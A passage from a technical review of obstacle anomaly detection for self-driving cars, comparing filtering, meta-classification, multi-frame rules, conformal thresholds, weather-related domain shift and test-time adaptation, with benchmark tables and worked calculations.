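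| FS Lost & Found, public images, 165 objects | 500 pixels | 1,160 | 56 | 113 | 121 |

In the first two rows, the filter seems to lose very few obstacles, but only because the network had already missed most of the tiny ones. A better anomaly score would detect more of them, so the same filter would discard more. Test sets can also hide this loss by excluding small obstacles. For their video tests, Rai and colleagues removed labelled obstacles smaller than 100 pixels from one set and smaller than 225 pixels from two others.

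A minimum component size in pixels also limits the distance at which an obstacle can be detected. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a camera sees a box 40 cm wide and high as a square with sides of $800/d$ pixels at a distance of $d$ metres. A 50-pixel minimum removes this box beyond about 113 metres, and a 500-pixel minimum removes it until it is 36 metres away, a distance that a vehicle at 100 km/h covers in 1.3 seconds. A filter that allows smaller components higher up the image, where the road is farther away, would keep some of these distant detections.

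### Meta-classification of components

Size is only one sign that a component is a false positive. Chan and colleagues trained a classifier that combines many signs, a step they call meta-classification because it classifies the network's own detections.

For each pixel, they compute the entropy and two other measures of uncertainty, $1-p_1$ and $1-p_1+p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the highest and second-highest class probabilities. The last measure is large when the top two classes are nearly tied. They then summarise each measure over the component, with separate values for its interior and its boundary, and add shape measures such as size and the ratio of interior to boundary pixels. A thin line of flagged pixels along a kerb has hardly any interior, so its ratio is much lower than that of a box.

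A logistic regression combines these measures $m_j$ into the probability that the component lies on a real obstacle:

$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j m_j)}}.$$

The weights $w_j$ and the offset $b$ are fitted to components already labeled as true or false. The software discards components with a low probability of being true. The calculation takes almost no time, and the weights show which measures matter. After training with outliers, entropy mattered most.

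| Entropy threshold, share of maximum | False regions | Missed obstacles | False regions after classifier | Missed after classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8,068 | 191 | 290 | 308 |
| 0.4 | 4,035 | 289 | 251 | 359 |
| 0.5 | 1,215 | 415 | 145 | 447 |
| 0.6 | 327 | 613 | 49 | 619 |
| 0.7 | 135 | 879 | 21 | 881 |

These counts cover the 1,203 test images of Lost and Found. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier removed 96% of the false regions but also discarded the detections of 117 real obstacles. The published $F_1$ values imply about 1,660 obstacles in total, so the share of obstacles missed rose from roughly 12% to 19%.

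Raising the threshold to 0.6 would also have left about 300 false regions, but it would have missed 613 obstacles instead of 308. A low threshold followed by a classifier therefore works much better than a high threshold alone.

Most of this gain does not depend on training with outliers. On the original network, the classifier cut false regions from 7,349 to 412 at the same threshold, with 302 obstacles missed. Chan and colleagues emphasise the total number of errors, which fell by 52% from the best setting of the original network without a classifier. That total gives false regions and missed obstacles equal weight, although they are not equally bad for a vehicle.

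The results are probably optimistic. Chan and colleagues tested the classifier on each component after training it on all the others from the same test set, so it had often seen almost the same component in a neighbouring video frame. The test was also lenient, since one pixel of overlap with an obstacle counted as a detection. A fairer test would leave whole streets and objects out of the training data.

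### Comparing segments with road and with obstacles

Meta-classification works only on regions that the pixel threshold has already produced. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the image into segments first, then classifies each segment as a whole.

Their method places an even grid of points over the image and asks SAM for the segment around each. It removes duplicates, poor segments and anything outside the road area. For each remaining segment, it takes a feature vector $x$ of 2,048 numbers from inside SAM and computes the likelihood ratio

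$$\text{LR}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{obstacle}}(x)}{p_{\text{free}}(x)}.$$

A segment counts as an obstacle if the ratio is at least 1. To estimate the two likelihoods, Shoeb and colleagues collected 10,000 feature vectors of free road and 10,000 of obstacles from labelled drives with a test vehicle. They tried Gaussian mixtures, normalising flows and nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour version compares the segment's average similarity to its five closest obstacle vectors with its average similarity to its five closest road vectors.

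| Version | *RoadObstacle21*: component $F_1$ | Component precision | Lost and Found: component $F_1$ | Component precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 78.4 | 81.9 | 72.6 | 95.9 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 76.9 | 84.2 | 69.2 | 92.0 |
| Normalising flows | 62.7 | 77.5 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

On Lost and Found, the nearest-neighbour version beat the best earlier component $F_1$ by almost 11 points. On *RoadObstacle21*, it led UNO by less than one point, which is too little to say which method is better. The flows separated the training segments best but did worst on new images, which suggests they overfitted to the training obstacles.

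The weak point is the division into segments. A small object that lies between two grid points may get no segment of its own, and the method then treats it as road. On Lost and Found, it misses more than 5% of the obstacle area this way, so it never reaches the 95% recall that FPR95 requires. A denser grid would find more small objects but require more computation. Prompting SAM only where another network's predictions are uncertain would reduce computation, but Shoeb and colleagues point out that it would miss any obstacle the other network labels as road with high confidence.

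They describe the method as needing no predefined threshold, but the cut-off of 1 is a threshold too. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, the theorem they cite, shows that a likelihood ratio gives the fewest misses for any fixed rate of false alarms. It does not show that 1 is the right cut-off. To minimise the expected cost, the system should report an obstacle when

$$\text{LR}(x) > \frac{P(\text{free})}{P(\text{obstacle})} \cdot \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

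If one segment in 10,000 were an obstacle and a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off would be 10. Shoeb and colleagues accept that a cut-off of 1 overestimates how common obstacles are, but prefer it for safety. The nearest-neighbour version uses a ratio of similarities rather than probabilities, so an engineer would still have to check the cut-off on held-out driving data.

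The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because Shoeb and colleagues used examples of obstacles on real roads, whereas most competing methods had only objects from unrelated photographs.

### Requiring several frames

A camera that delivers 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If each frame of empty road has a 1% chance of a false alarm, that makes 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring a detection in three frames in a row seems to solve the problem, since

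$$36{,}000 \times 0.01^3 = 0.036,$$

or about one false alarm every 28 hours. The same rule lowers an 80% chance of detecting an obstacle to $0.8^3$, or 51%.

Both results assume that errors in successive frames are independent, which they are not. A wet patch or an odd road marking that gets a high score in one frame will usually get one in the next, a tenth of a second later. Rai and colleagues base their argument for video methods on this strong correlation between consecutive frames.

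Suppose 1% of frames are still false alarms, but each false frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 360 false frames then form about 36 episodes an hour, each lasting ten frames on average. Each episode has a $0.9^2$, or 81%, chance of reaching a third frame, so the rule leaves about 29 false alarms an hour, roughly 800 times as many as if false alarms were independent between frames.

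Correlated errors also change how many obstacles the three-frame rule misses. If the network detects 80% of obstacles in every frame and never detects the other 20%, the rule causes no additional misses, but waiting longer doesn't help detect the remaining obstacles. If errors are independent, the chance of detecting an obstacle in all three frames of a single set is 51%, but the chance of three detections in a row somewhere in the ten frames of a full second is 96%.

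Waiting for the third frame also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. A milder rule accepts a detection that appears in any two of three frames. If errors are independent, this rule keeps 90% of detections but allows up to 11 false alarms an hour.

Any such rule must also match regions between frames. A region grows and moves in the image as the vehicle approaches, so the software must predict where it will appear next. If the prediction is wrong, a real obstacle looks like several brief detections and never raises an alarm.

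### A network that processes video

A network can use earlier frames while it computes the scores, instead of checking separate detections afterwards. Rai and colleagues built CC-SAM2 to do this, starting from SAM 2, the video version of SAM. SAM 2 stores information from its earlier predictions in a memory and combines it with the features of the current frame. Because SAM 2 outlines objects without naming them, Rai and colleagues added a decoder with one output for each known class and trained only the decoder. The anomaly score is the negative of the highest class output, much like the maximum logit score.

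Rai and colleagues also measured whether predictions stay consistent across frames. An existing measure, video consistency, takes the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a clip and gives the share that the method also marks in every frame. A method that marked the entire image in every frame would score 100%. They therefore computed the same measure for the background and took the harmonic mean of the two, which would be zero for that method.

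The table compares CC-SAM2 with the best single-frame result in each category. All values are percentages. Street Obstacle Sequences has staged obstacles in Germany, and LidarSOD has small obstacles on Indian roads. On Apolloscape, Rai and colleagues tested only two single-frame methods.

| Video set | FPR95: CC-SAM2 | Single frame | Component $F_1$: CC-SAM2 | Single frame | Consistency: CC-SAM2 | Single frame |
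|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 6.2 | 22.8 | 14.7 | 46.7 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| Street Obstacle Sequences | 3.7 | 7.7 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 43.3 | 60.2 |
| LidarSOD | 25.6 | 26.1 | 3.3 | 14.9 | 40.5 | 37.8 |
| Apolloscape | 3.9 | 64.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 1.6 |

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on all four datasets, but single-frame methods outline obstacles better on the three with short clips. CC-SAM2 is clearly more consistent only on Apolloscape, whose clips average more than 1,000 frames. On Street Obstacle Sequences, the plain maximum logit is far more consistent than CC-SAM2.

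None of the methods would work as an alarm on Apolloscape. Obstacles make up only about 0.02% of its pixels, so an FPR95 of 3.9% means roughly 200 wrongly flagged pixels for each obstacle pixel.

The tests also do not show that the additional frames cause the lower FPR95. Two other video networks had an FPR95 of 27% and 58% on Lost and Found, no better than the best single-frame method, so SAM 2's extensive pretraining may explain much of the difference. Rai and colleagues varied the number of input frames but did not report results for a single-frame version of CC-SAM2. On Street Obstacle Sequences, AP fell from 65% with two frames to 43% with four and 17% with eight. They suspect that AP fell because the labelled frames, only three per second, are too far apart, and that more frames would help at a higher frame rate.

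### False alarms per hour of driving

Of the measures in the usual benchmarks, component counts are the closest to a count of alarms. On *RoadObstacle21*, with an overlap cut-off of 0.25, entropy maximisation missed 136 of 388 obstacles and reported 151 false regions in 327 images, or 0.46 per image. At 36,000 frames an hour, that rate would give more than 16,000 false alarms an hour, but this figure does not describe ordinary driving.

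Every scene has a staged obstacle, and some show difficult surfaces such as gravel or cracked asphalt. In a continuous drive, one odd patch of road could appear in thirty successive frames and still cause only one alarm, but the benchmark's photographs are not continuous. A region that covers a real obstacle but spreads too far beyond it also counts as false, although braking for it would be right. These differences make results on the benchmark look worse than they would in ordinary driving. However, Chan and colleagues also supplied the true road outline and used the test labels to set the threshold and the size limit, which makes the results look better.

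The 35% miss rate does not carry over either, because a vehicle driving towards an object gets many chances to detect it. But a detection in the last few frames may come too late.

Only long recordings of ordinary driving can give a rate per hour, and a low rate takes many hours to demonstrate. Suppose false alarms occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of a test of $T$ hours without any is then

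$$P(\text{no false alarm}) = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

To claim with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once per 100 hours, we need a test long enough that, at that rate, the chance of seeing no false alarms is at most 5%. For a test of $T$ hours, this requires $e^{-0.01\,T} \le 0.05$, so $T$ must be at least about 300 hours, or 15,000 kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. One false alarm during the test raises the requirement to about 474 hours, and two raise it to about 630.

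The test hours must also resemble later use, with the same mix of roads and weather. Engineers have to fix the threshold before the test and repeat the test if they change the network. Even then, passing the test gives no information about how many obstacles the system misses, because a system that never raised an alarm would also pass.

### Statistical guarantees for a threshold

Conformal prediction, a general method for setting limits from recorded data, can choose the threshold and give a guarantee at the same time. Suppose an engineer has $n$ hours of recordings without obstacles. For each hour, let $m_i$ be the highest threshold at which the system would still have raised a false alarm. The engineer sorts these values from low to high and sets the threshold just above the value in position

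$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

Suppose the next hour of driving is exchangeable with the $n$ recorded hours, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ hours is equally likely. Then the chance of a false alarm in that hour is at most $\alpha$, because its value is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions in sorted order. The method needs no assumption about the network or the distribution of its scores.

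For a chance of 1% per hour, $n$ must be at least 99, and with exactly 99 hours the threshold lies just above the highest value recorded. However, the guarantee is an average over all the sets of recordings the engineer might have made, and an unusually easy set gives a threshold that is too low. Being 95% sure that this particular threshold keeps the chance below 1% requires $0.99^n$ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 independent hours, almost the same amount of driving as the clean test requires.

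The critical assumption is exchangeability, which fails for single frames because neighbouring frames resemble each other far more than frames from different drives. Treating 36,000 frames from one hour as separate samples would make the guarantee meaningless. Whole hours are safer units, but hours from the same road or week can still resemble each other, and a new city or season breaks the assumption.

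The same method can limit missed obstacles. With 388 recorded obstacles, as many as in *RoadObstacle21*, the engineer would find the highest threshold at which the system still detects each obstacle, then set the alarm threshold to the 19th-lowest of these 388 values. The chance of missing the next obstacle would then be at most 19 in 389, or 4.9%. This threshold may be far below the one that limits false alarms, and the system can meet both limits only if the score separates obstacles from road well enough.

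The guarantee for missed obstacles is also much harder to justify, because an engineer can sample ordinary driving but nobody can draw a representative sample of unknown objects. A set of stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps is not exchangeable with the torn tyres and lost ladders on a motorway, so the 4.9% would hold only for objects like those the engineer had already collected.

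## Performance in the dark, in bad weather and in unfamiliar places

A threshold chosen on held-out driving recordings limits false alarms only while the road looks as it did in those recordings. Rain, nightfall or a move to another country changes how the road looks without adding any new kind of object. Such a change in light, weather, camera or place between training and use is called domain shift. Ideally, an anomaly score would rise only on unknown objects, but actual scores measure how unfamiliar a pixel is to the network, so a wet road can score as high as a cardboard box.

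### Why ordinary road can score high

Most of the networks described so far learned what a road looks like from Cityscapes, where the streets are mainly well paved and even in colour. Gao, Yan and He (2023) point out in *ATTA* that the dataset has no scenes with snow, rain, fog or darkness.

Wet asphalt reflects the sky, house fronts and brake lights, so parts of other objects appear on the road surface. A shadow makes a dark patch with a sharp edge, like the outline of an object. Headlights produce a bright spot surrounded by near-black road. Snow turns grey asphalt white and hides the kerb, and falling flakes add small bright specks across the image.

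Darkness, bad weather and unfamiliar places can all lower the logit for road and move the feature vectors away from those of the training images. Anomaly scores based on maximum logit, energy, density or distance then rise even on a road with no obstacles. Softmax entropy also rises if a second class, such as sidewalk or wall, becomes plausible. The way a photograph was taken can also cause false positives, as happens with some web photographs in Road Anomaly that were taken from beside the road or have a blurred background.

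### Why dark obstacles can score low

Darkness can also hide an obstacle by reducing the contrast that an anomaly score depends on. Suppose a camera records asphalt at a brightness of 100 and a black tyre at 60 in daylight. With a fiftieth of the light, the values would be 2 and 1.2, less than one brightness level apart. Amplifying the image would also amplify the sensor noise.

In the dark, the feature vector of a tyre on the road can be almost the same as that of the road around it. If the network confidently labels the whole area as road, the tyre gets a low anomaly score. If the network assigns low logits to everything in the dark, the tyre scores high but so does the road, and no threshold can separate them.

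### How a small shift multiplies false positives

Suppose the scores of ordinary road pixels follow a Gaussian distribution, and the engineer has set the threshold three standard deviations above the mean. The share of normal pixels above it is

$$1 - \Phi(3) = 0.13\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If rain raises every road score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only two standard deviations above the new mean, and the share becomes

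$$1 - \Phi(2) = 2.3\%.$$

An average *RoadObstacle21* image has 810,000 pixels of normal road. If their mean score increased by one standard deviation, the number of wrongly flagged pixels would rise from about 1,100 to 18,400, or 2.3%. An increase of two standard deviations would raise it to about 129,000. If the mean stayed the same but the spread of the scores grew by half, the threshold would be two standard deviations above the mean instead of three, and 2.3% of the pixels would again be wrongly flagged.

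These shifts also affect benchmark results, because the same threshold applies to dry and snowy scenes. A method can give every obstacle a higher score than the road in the same image and still do badly if its scores are generally higher in some images than in others.

### Unfamiliar road surfaces

A change of road alone can cause this problem, even in good weather. Chan and colleagues ran the same methods on Lost and Found, whose streets and camera resemble those of Cityscapes, and on RoadObstacle21, whose roads are more varied.

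| Score | Lost and Found: AP | FPR95 | *RoadObstacle21*: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding density | 61.7 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 46.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.2 | 36.0 | 3.7 | 50.6 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 30.1 | 33.2 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Entropy maximisation | 77.9 | 9.7 | 85.1 | 0.8 |

The two scores fitted to the features of Cityscapes images were among the best on Lost and Found without outlier training, but lost most of their AP on the other roads. Chan and colleagues attribute this drop to domain shift, particularly the variety of road surfaces. The component counts support that explanation for the density score, which responded to much of the road as well as to the obstacles. At the most lenient overlap cut-off, it found 243 of the 388 obstacles, far more than maximum softmax probability did, but also reported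 10,972 false regions, about 34 per image.

The evidence for an effect of the road surface is weaker for Mahalanobis distance. Its FPR95 hardly changed, and some of the drop in AP is due to the smaller share of obstacle pixels in *RoadObstacle21*. The objects and cameras also differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of the surface.

Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, found a similar drop on 105 daylight photographs that later became part of *RoadObstacle21*. When they scored only the road area, the density score's AP fell from 71.7% on FS Lost & Found to 2.3% on their own photographs, while the AP of softmax entropy barely changed, from 27.5% to 26.2%. Unfamiliar texture therefore seems to harm a score that models the features more than one that uses only the class probabilities, although the entropy score was weak on both sets.

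Tests on Indian roads are harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues report weak results for all their methods on a dataset of small obstacles from India, and the video method of Rai and colleagues flagged far more normal pixels on Indian roads than on Lost and Found. But in the dataset Chan and colleagues used, an average obstacle covers only 0.03% of the image, less than half the share in Lost and Found. The dataset's makers also chose difficult conditions, such as low light, to test other sensors. The location, the size of the obstacles and the darkness could all have contributed to the weak results.

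### Snowfall

Lis and colleagues also photographed obstacles during a snowfall. They kept these 55 frames separate because the conditions were so different from anything in the methods' training data. Besides the falling flakes, a water drop on the lens could hide part of the scene.

| Method | Daylight: AP | FPR95 | Snowfall: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing obstacles (Lis and colleagues) | 85.4 | 1.8 | 54.6 | 11.1 |
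| Outlier detection head | 70.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 54.0 |
| Image re-creation from labels | 34.5 | 4.1 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Softmax entropy | 26.2 | 10.9 | 2.9 | 60.9 |
| Learned embedding density | 2.3 | 27.8 | 0.9 | 38.6 |

The outlier detection head is the most worrying case. It had the lowest FPR95 in daylight, and its training included auxiliary outliers and a second, larger collection of street images, but it was nearly useless in the snow. All 55 snow frames come from one location, so the exact figures could be quite different on another snowy road.

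The method of Lis and colleagues was more robust because it compares each patch of road with the rest of the same image. It removes patches of 200 by 200 pixels from the road and fills each from the surrounding image, which tends to erase any obstacle in the patch. A second network then looks for important differences between the original and the filled image. Snow on the road also appears in the filled patch, so it causes less of a difference than it would in a comparison with Cityscapes roads. When Lis and colleagues gave the second network two copies of the original image instead, AP fell by 3 points in daylight and by 23 points in snow, from 55% to 32%.

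Lis and colleagues added noise to the training images so that the network would tolerate coarse asphalt, which improved its results in daylight but worsened them in snow. In daylight, AP rose from 77.7% to 84.7% and FPR95 fell from 14.8% to 2.3%. In snow, AP fell from 65.7% to 55.3% and FPR95 rose from 3.8% to 10.8%. They conclude that no single change solves domain shift.

Lis and colleagues also show a failure in ordinary weather, with an obstacle beside a vehicle's shadow. The segmentation network classifies the obstacle as background, so it falls outside the predicted road and the detector never examines it. Cases like this raised the method's FPR95 on the FS Lost & Found test images from 1.0% with the true road outline to 99.1% with the predicted one. They argue that the vehicle remains safe because it drives only on predicted road, but that holds only if the planner uses the predicted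 outline unchanged. Software that smooths the outline could put the obstacle back on the road without an anomaly score.

### Fog, night and generated weather

Chan and colleagues left *RoadObstacle21*'s 85 night and bad-weather photographs out of their experiments because of the large domain shift, so the main results provide little evidence about performance in the hardest conditions. Scoring on *RoadAnomaly21* also excludes regions that a strong domain shift made ambiguous.

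Real photographs of obstacles in such conditions are scarce, so researchers often alter or generate images instead. This lets them change the weather while keeping the objects the same. Gao, Yan and He added fog, colour changes and blur, each with a probability of one half, to the 30 public images of FS Static. All six scores they tested then had an FPR95 of about 90% or more, compared with 1.5% to 24% on the original images.

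Fog caused most of the drop in performance for PEBAL, the strongest of the six methods. With fog alone, its AP fell from 92.1% to 1.6% and its FPR95 rose from 1.5% to 91.8%. With blur alone, it still had an AP of 89.5% and an FPR95 of 2.1%. In fog, an unknown pixel outscored a normal pixel only 48% of the time, slightly less often than by chance. A higher threshold could not fix this, because the scores no longer tended to rank unknown pixels above normal ones.

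*ClimaOoD* suggests that bad weather has a much smaller effect. Liu and colleagues used image generators to make a test set of 1,200 pictures showing 93 kinds of unknown object in six kinds of place and six kinds of weather or light. They report that average FPR95 rises from 7.8% in clear weather to 11.0% in adverse conditions. Those figures do not match their detailed results, in which the average over four methods and six places rises from 14.5% to 15.4%, with increases of 0.6 to 1.7 points for individual methods.

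In these results, the kind of place affects performance more than the weather does. In clear conditions, RbA's FPR95 rises from 20% on highways to 35% in tunnels, and UNO's rises from 4.8% to 10.4%. Liu and colleagues write that tunnels and night scenes cause the largest losses, but their detailed results combine night with the other adverse conditions, so the effect of darkness alone remains unclear.

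The large difference between the two tests probably comes more from how the images were made than from the methods. Researchers can add fog of any density. Liu and colleagues selected their test images by hand and favoured those with clear labels, which could have removed the scenes where weather hides the most. An image generator may also place a sharp, well-lit sofa in a dark street where a real one would be barely visible. Neither test can show how often a vehicle would miss a dark object on a real road at night.

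ACDC-POC is closer to real driving. It consists of 200 real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, to which a generative model added unknown objects. On this dataset, *Generalize or Detect?* (Gao et al., 2024) reports that the network used with Residual Pattern Learning has a mean IoU on known classes of 71% in fog but only 24% at night. Any later step that relies on the predicted road outline would also be less reliable at night.

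Liu and colleagues also list ComsAmy, a 2025 dataset that covers more kinds of weather and scenes than earlier ones but has only 468 images. The 2024 drives in London, the New Forest and Scotland, mentioned earlier, did test performance across different places, but they measured wrong labels rather than missed obstacles.

### Training on varied weather

Adding images with more kinds of weather to the training set can make a network worse at finding obstacles. Training it to ignore changes in appearance may also teach it to ignore whatever makes an obstacle look unusual. Gao and colleagues measured both effects with DeepLabv3+ on ACDC-POC and on MUAD, a set of 240 computer-generated driving scenes. All figures in the table are percentages.

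| Training | ACDC-POC: AP | FPR95 | Mean IoU | MUAD: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 | 55.5 | 46.9 | 1.3 | 72.8 |
| Altered street images | 2.1 | 72.8 | 48.6 | 1.0 | 81.1 |
| Residual Pattern Learning | 77.8 | 1.2 | 46.4 | 27.7 | 24.5 |
| Outliers and altered images | 80.7 | 1.3 | 46.8 | 21.0 | 20.4 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 82.4 | 1.0 | 54.1 | 36.1 | 18.7 |

The altered street images had changes in colour, contrast, sharpness and other properties. They improved the labels slightly on ACDC-POC but made detection worse on both sets. Adding auxiliary outliers greatly improved detection but did not improve the labels. Such a network can also mistake a known object that looks different for an unknown one, such as a car in an unusual colour or a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothes.

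MultiShiftSeg, the method from *Generalize or Detect?*, trains on scenes in which the weather and the objects change together.

1. They paste the outline of an unknown object into the label map of a Cityscapes image.
2. A generative model draws a complete new street from this map. A text description specifies one of 100 cities, one of five kinds of weather, and day or night.
3. Software rejects the picture if the object is missing or looks like a known class.
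4. With the segmentation network frozen, training adjusts only the function that computes the anomaly score.
5. Training then adjusts the network's features too, and ignores the 20% of generated pixels with the largest label errors, since the generator may have drawn something other than the map specified.

The loss compares the scores of different pixels instead of setting fixed targets. Let $u_o$ be the score of an unknown pixel, $u_i$ that of a known pixel in an original image and $u_c$ that of a known pixel in a generated one. Two parts of the loss are

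$$\max(0,\; 10 - (u_o - u_i)) \quad \text{and} \quad \max(0,\; 5 - (u_o - u_c)).$$

Suppose clear road scores −12 and the generated snowy road scores −7. The first two parts of the loss are both zero only if an unknown pixel scores at least −2. A third part compares each original image with its generated version and penalises known pixels that score higher in the generated one, which discourages the network from treating snow as an anomaly.

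The new images can improve detection even without the new loss. When Gao and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly on them instead of on pasted COCO objects, its AP on ACDC-POC rose from 73.8% to 86.2% and its FPR95 fell from 3.6% to 1.1%. But the same images made Residual Pattern Learning worse on the ten public images of *RoadAnomaly21*, where its FPR95 rose from 7.2% to 23.9%. This method adds a branch that learns partly from the predictions of the frozen original network. Gao and colleagues suggest that these predictions are often wrong in unfamiliar weather, so the branch learns from bad examples.

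Training on ClimaOoD images also improves detection, although Liu and colleagues measured the gains on existing benchmarks. For Residual Pattern Learning, AP on Road Anomaly rose from 71.6% to 78.9% and FPR95 fell from 17.8% to 14.3%. They also compared training sets of equal size on RoadAnomaly21. Clear city scenes alone lowered FPR95 from 7.2% to 6.9%, while the full range of places and weather lowered it to 6.0%, so most of the gain came from variety. They did not repeat the comparison of clear and adverse weather with the retrained networks, so it is unknown whether the training narrows that gap.

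### Adapting the network to each image

Training images cannot cover every combination of road, light and weather, so test-time adaptation adjusts the network to each test image without using labels. Anomaly-aware test-time adaptation (ATTA) does this in two steps.

The first step changes the network's batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside many layers. Each of these layers subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both stored during training. Fog changes the values throughout the image, so the stored numbers no longer fit. For each layer $l$, ATTA computes the mean $\mu_l(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l(x)$ of the current image $x$ and compares them with the stored values $\mu_l^{tr}$ and $\sigma_l^{tr}$:

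$$D(x) = \sum_l \left[ \log\frac{\sigma_l^{tr}}{\sigma_l(x)} + \frac{\sigma_l(x)^2 + (\mu_l(x)-\mu_l^{tr})^2}{2(\sigma_l^{tr})^2} - \frac{1}{2} \right].$$

Each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussians, which is zero when they are identical. A sigmoid function, fitted to the variation among training images, turns the sum into a probability $P$ that the image comes from an unfamiliar domain. The layer then uses a mixture of both means,

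$$\hat{\mu}_l = P\,\mu_l(x) + (1-P)\,\mu_l^{tr},$$

and mixes the variances in the same way. Suppose the stored mean is 0, the mean in a foggy image is 1 and both standard deviations are 1. That layer adds 0.5 to $D$. If $P$ comes out at 0.8, the layer subtracts 0.8, and a typical value in the foggy image becomes 0.2 instead of 1. On a clear image, $P$ is near zero and the network stays almost unchanged.

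The second step trains the last block of the network on the image. ATTA fits two Gaussians to the image's anomaly scores, one for normal pixels and one for unknown ones, and uses them to estimate the probability that each pixel is unknown. It treats pixels with a probability below 0.3 as normal and those above 0.6 as unknown, and ignores the rest. A single update then makes the network more confident in these provisional labels. Afterwards, ATTA restores the original weights for the next image.

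The table shows PEBAL alone and with three forms of adaptation. "Image statistics only" completely replaces the stored means and variances with the image's own. Tent also adjusts the network to lower its softmax entropy.

| Method | FS Static: AP | FPR95 | FS Static, altered: AP | FPR95 | FS Lost & Found: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 92.1 | 1.5 | 57.0 | 97.2 | 58.8 | 4.8 |
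| Image statistics only | 86.5 | 2.3 | 82.0 | 4.3 | 35.0 | 29.4 |
| Tent | 82.4 | 4.1 | 81.4 | 4.4 | 35.3 | 29.5 |
| ATTA | 93.6 | 1.2 | 87.1 | 2.9 | 65.6 | 4.5 |

All three methods recover most of the performance lost on the altered images, but the two simpler ones greatly reduce performance on FS Lost & Found, whose streets already resemble the training data. ATTA avoids this because it changes little when an image is similar to the training data. Its result on the altered images is probably somewhat optimistic, since the researchers also used those images to choose its settings.

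ATTA also improved results on real roads. On *RoadObstacle21*, PEBAL's AP rose from 5.0% to 76.5% and its FPR95 fell from 12.7% to 2.8%. On Road Anomaly, the first step alone raised AP from 45.1% to 55.8%, and adding the second raised it to 59.1%. PEBAL's failure on unfamiliar roads therefore seems to have been largely a normalisation problem. ATTA helped weaker anomaly scores much less. With the plain energy score on FS Lost & Found, AP rose by only 1.4 points and FPR95 got slightly worse.

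Many newer networks use layer normalisation, which already computes its statistics from each image, so ATTA's first step does not apply to them. The second step can still help. It raised the energy score's AP on Road Anomaly from 75.6% to 84.8% with Segmenter, a transformer that uses layer normalisation.

ATTA's added processing time is a practical obstacle. On an older TITAN Xp graphics card, it increased the time per image from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds, and a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 42 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. Checking for domain shift only once while conditions stay the same would cut the total to 1.5 seconds per image. ATTA also increased memory use from 1.2 GB to 3.4 GB.

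### Adapting to the obstacle itself

An image that needs adaptation may also contain an obstacle, and Tent cannot distinguish uncertainty caused by the unfamiliar conditions from uncertainty caused by the obstacle. The box pixel from the earlier example has a 97% probability of being road. Lowering its entropy moves that probability towards 100%, which reduces the anomaly score that should have revealed the box.

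ATTA reduces this risk by allowing some pixels to count as unknown, but its provisional labels come from the network's own scores, so adaptation can strengthen a miss as well as a correct detection. For example, if a dark tyre starts with an unknown-probability of 0.2, ATTA treats it as road and trains the network to lower that probability further.

Empty roads could cause the opposite error. ATTA always fits two groups of scores, so in an image with no unknown object, the higher group may be glare or a puddle. The method gives more weight to pixels marked as unknown because they are usually rare. If 2,500 of an image's two million pixels are marked as unknown, each counts about 800 times as much as a normal one, so a few thousand pixels of glare could strongly influence the update. The usual test sets would hardly reveal this problem, since nearly every image in them contains an obstacle.

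Small obstacles affect the normalisation step less than large ones. A box of 2,500 pixels covers about 0.12% of a 1920 by 1080 image. If its values were ten standard deviations from the rest, it would move the mean by 0.012 standard deviations. An animal with such values that filled a third of the image would move the mean by more than three standard deviations, and the network would partly adapt to the animal.

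Restoring the original weights after every image prevents errors from accumulating. When Gao and colleagues let the updates continue from image to image on Road Anomaly, FPR95 was 51% or 68%, depending on the order of the images, compared with 34% when they reset the network each time. Those photographs are unrelated, so continuous updates might work better on video. But an obstacle stays in view for many frames, and each frame could train the network further to ignore it.

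### A monitor for the whole image

The probability $P$ can also be used by itself to indicate whether the scene as a whole looks unfamiliar, while the anomaly score marks unfamiliar pixels within it. A separate monitor could compute $P$ without changing the network, which would avoid the risk of the network adapting to the obstacle. For networks without batch normalisation, an engineer could instead compare an image's average feature vector with those of the training images.

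The engineer could use the monitor to select a different threshold. This would mean sorting the held-out recordings by the monitor's output and choosing a threshold for each range of outputs. Whether this works depends on how domain shift affects the obstacles' anomaly scores. The table continues the Gaussian example, with all standard deviations equal to 1.

| Situation | Mean road score | Mean obstacle score | Threshold | Road flagged | Obstacle pixels flagged |
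|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0.13% | 98% |
| Both scores rise, threshold unchanged | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2.3% | 99.9% |
| Both scores rise, threshold raised | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.13% | 98% |
| Only road scores rise, threshold raised | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.13% | 84% |
| Road scores rise, obstacle scores fall | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.13% | 50% |

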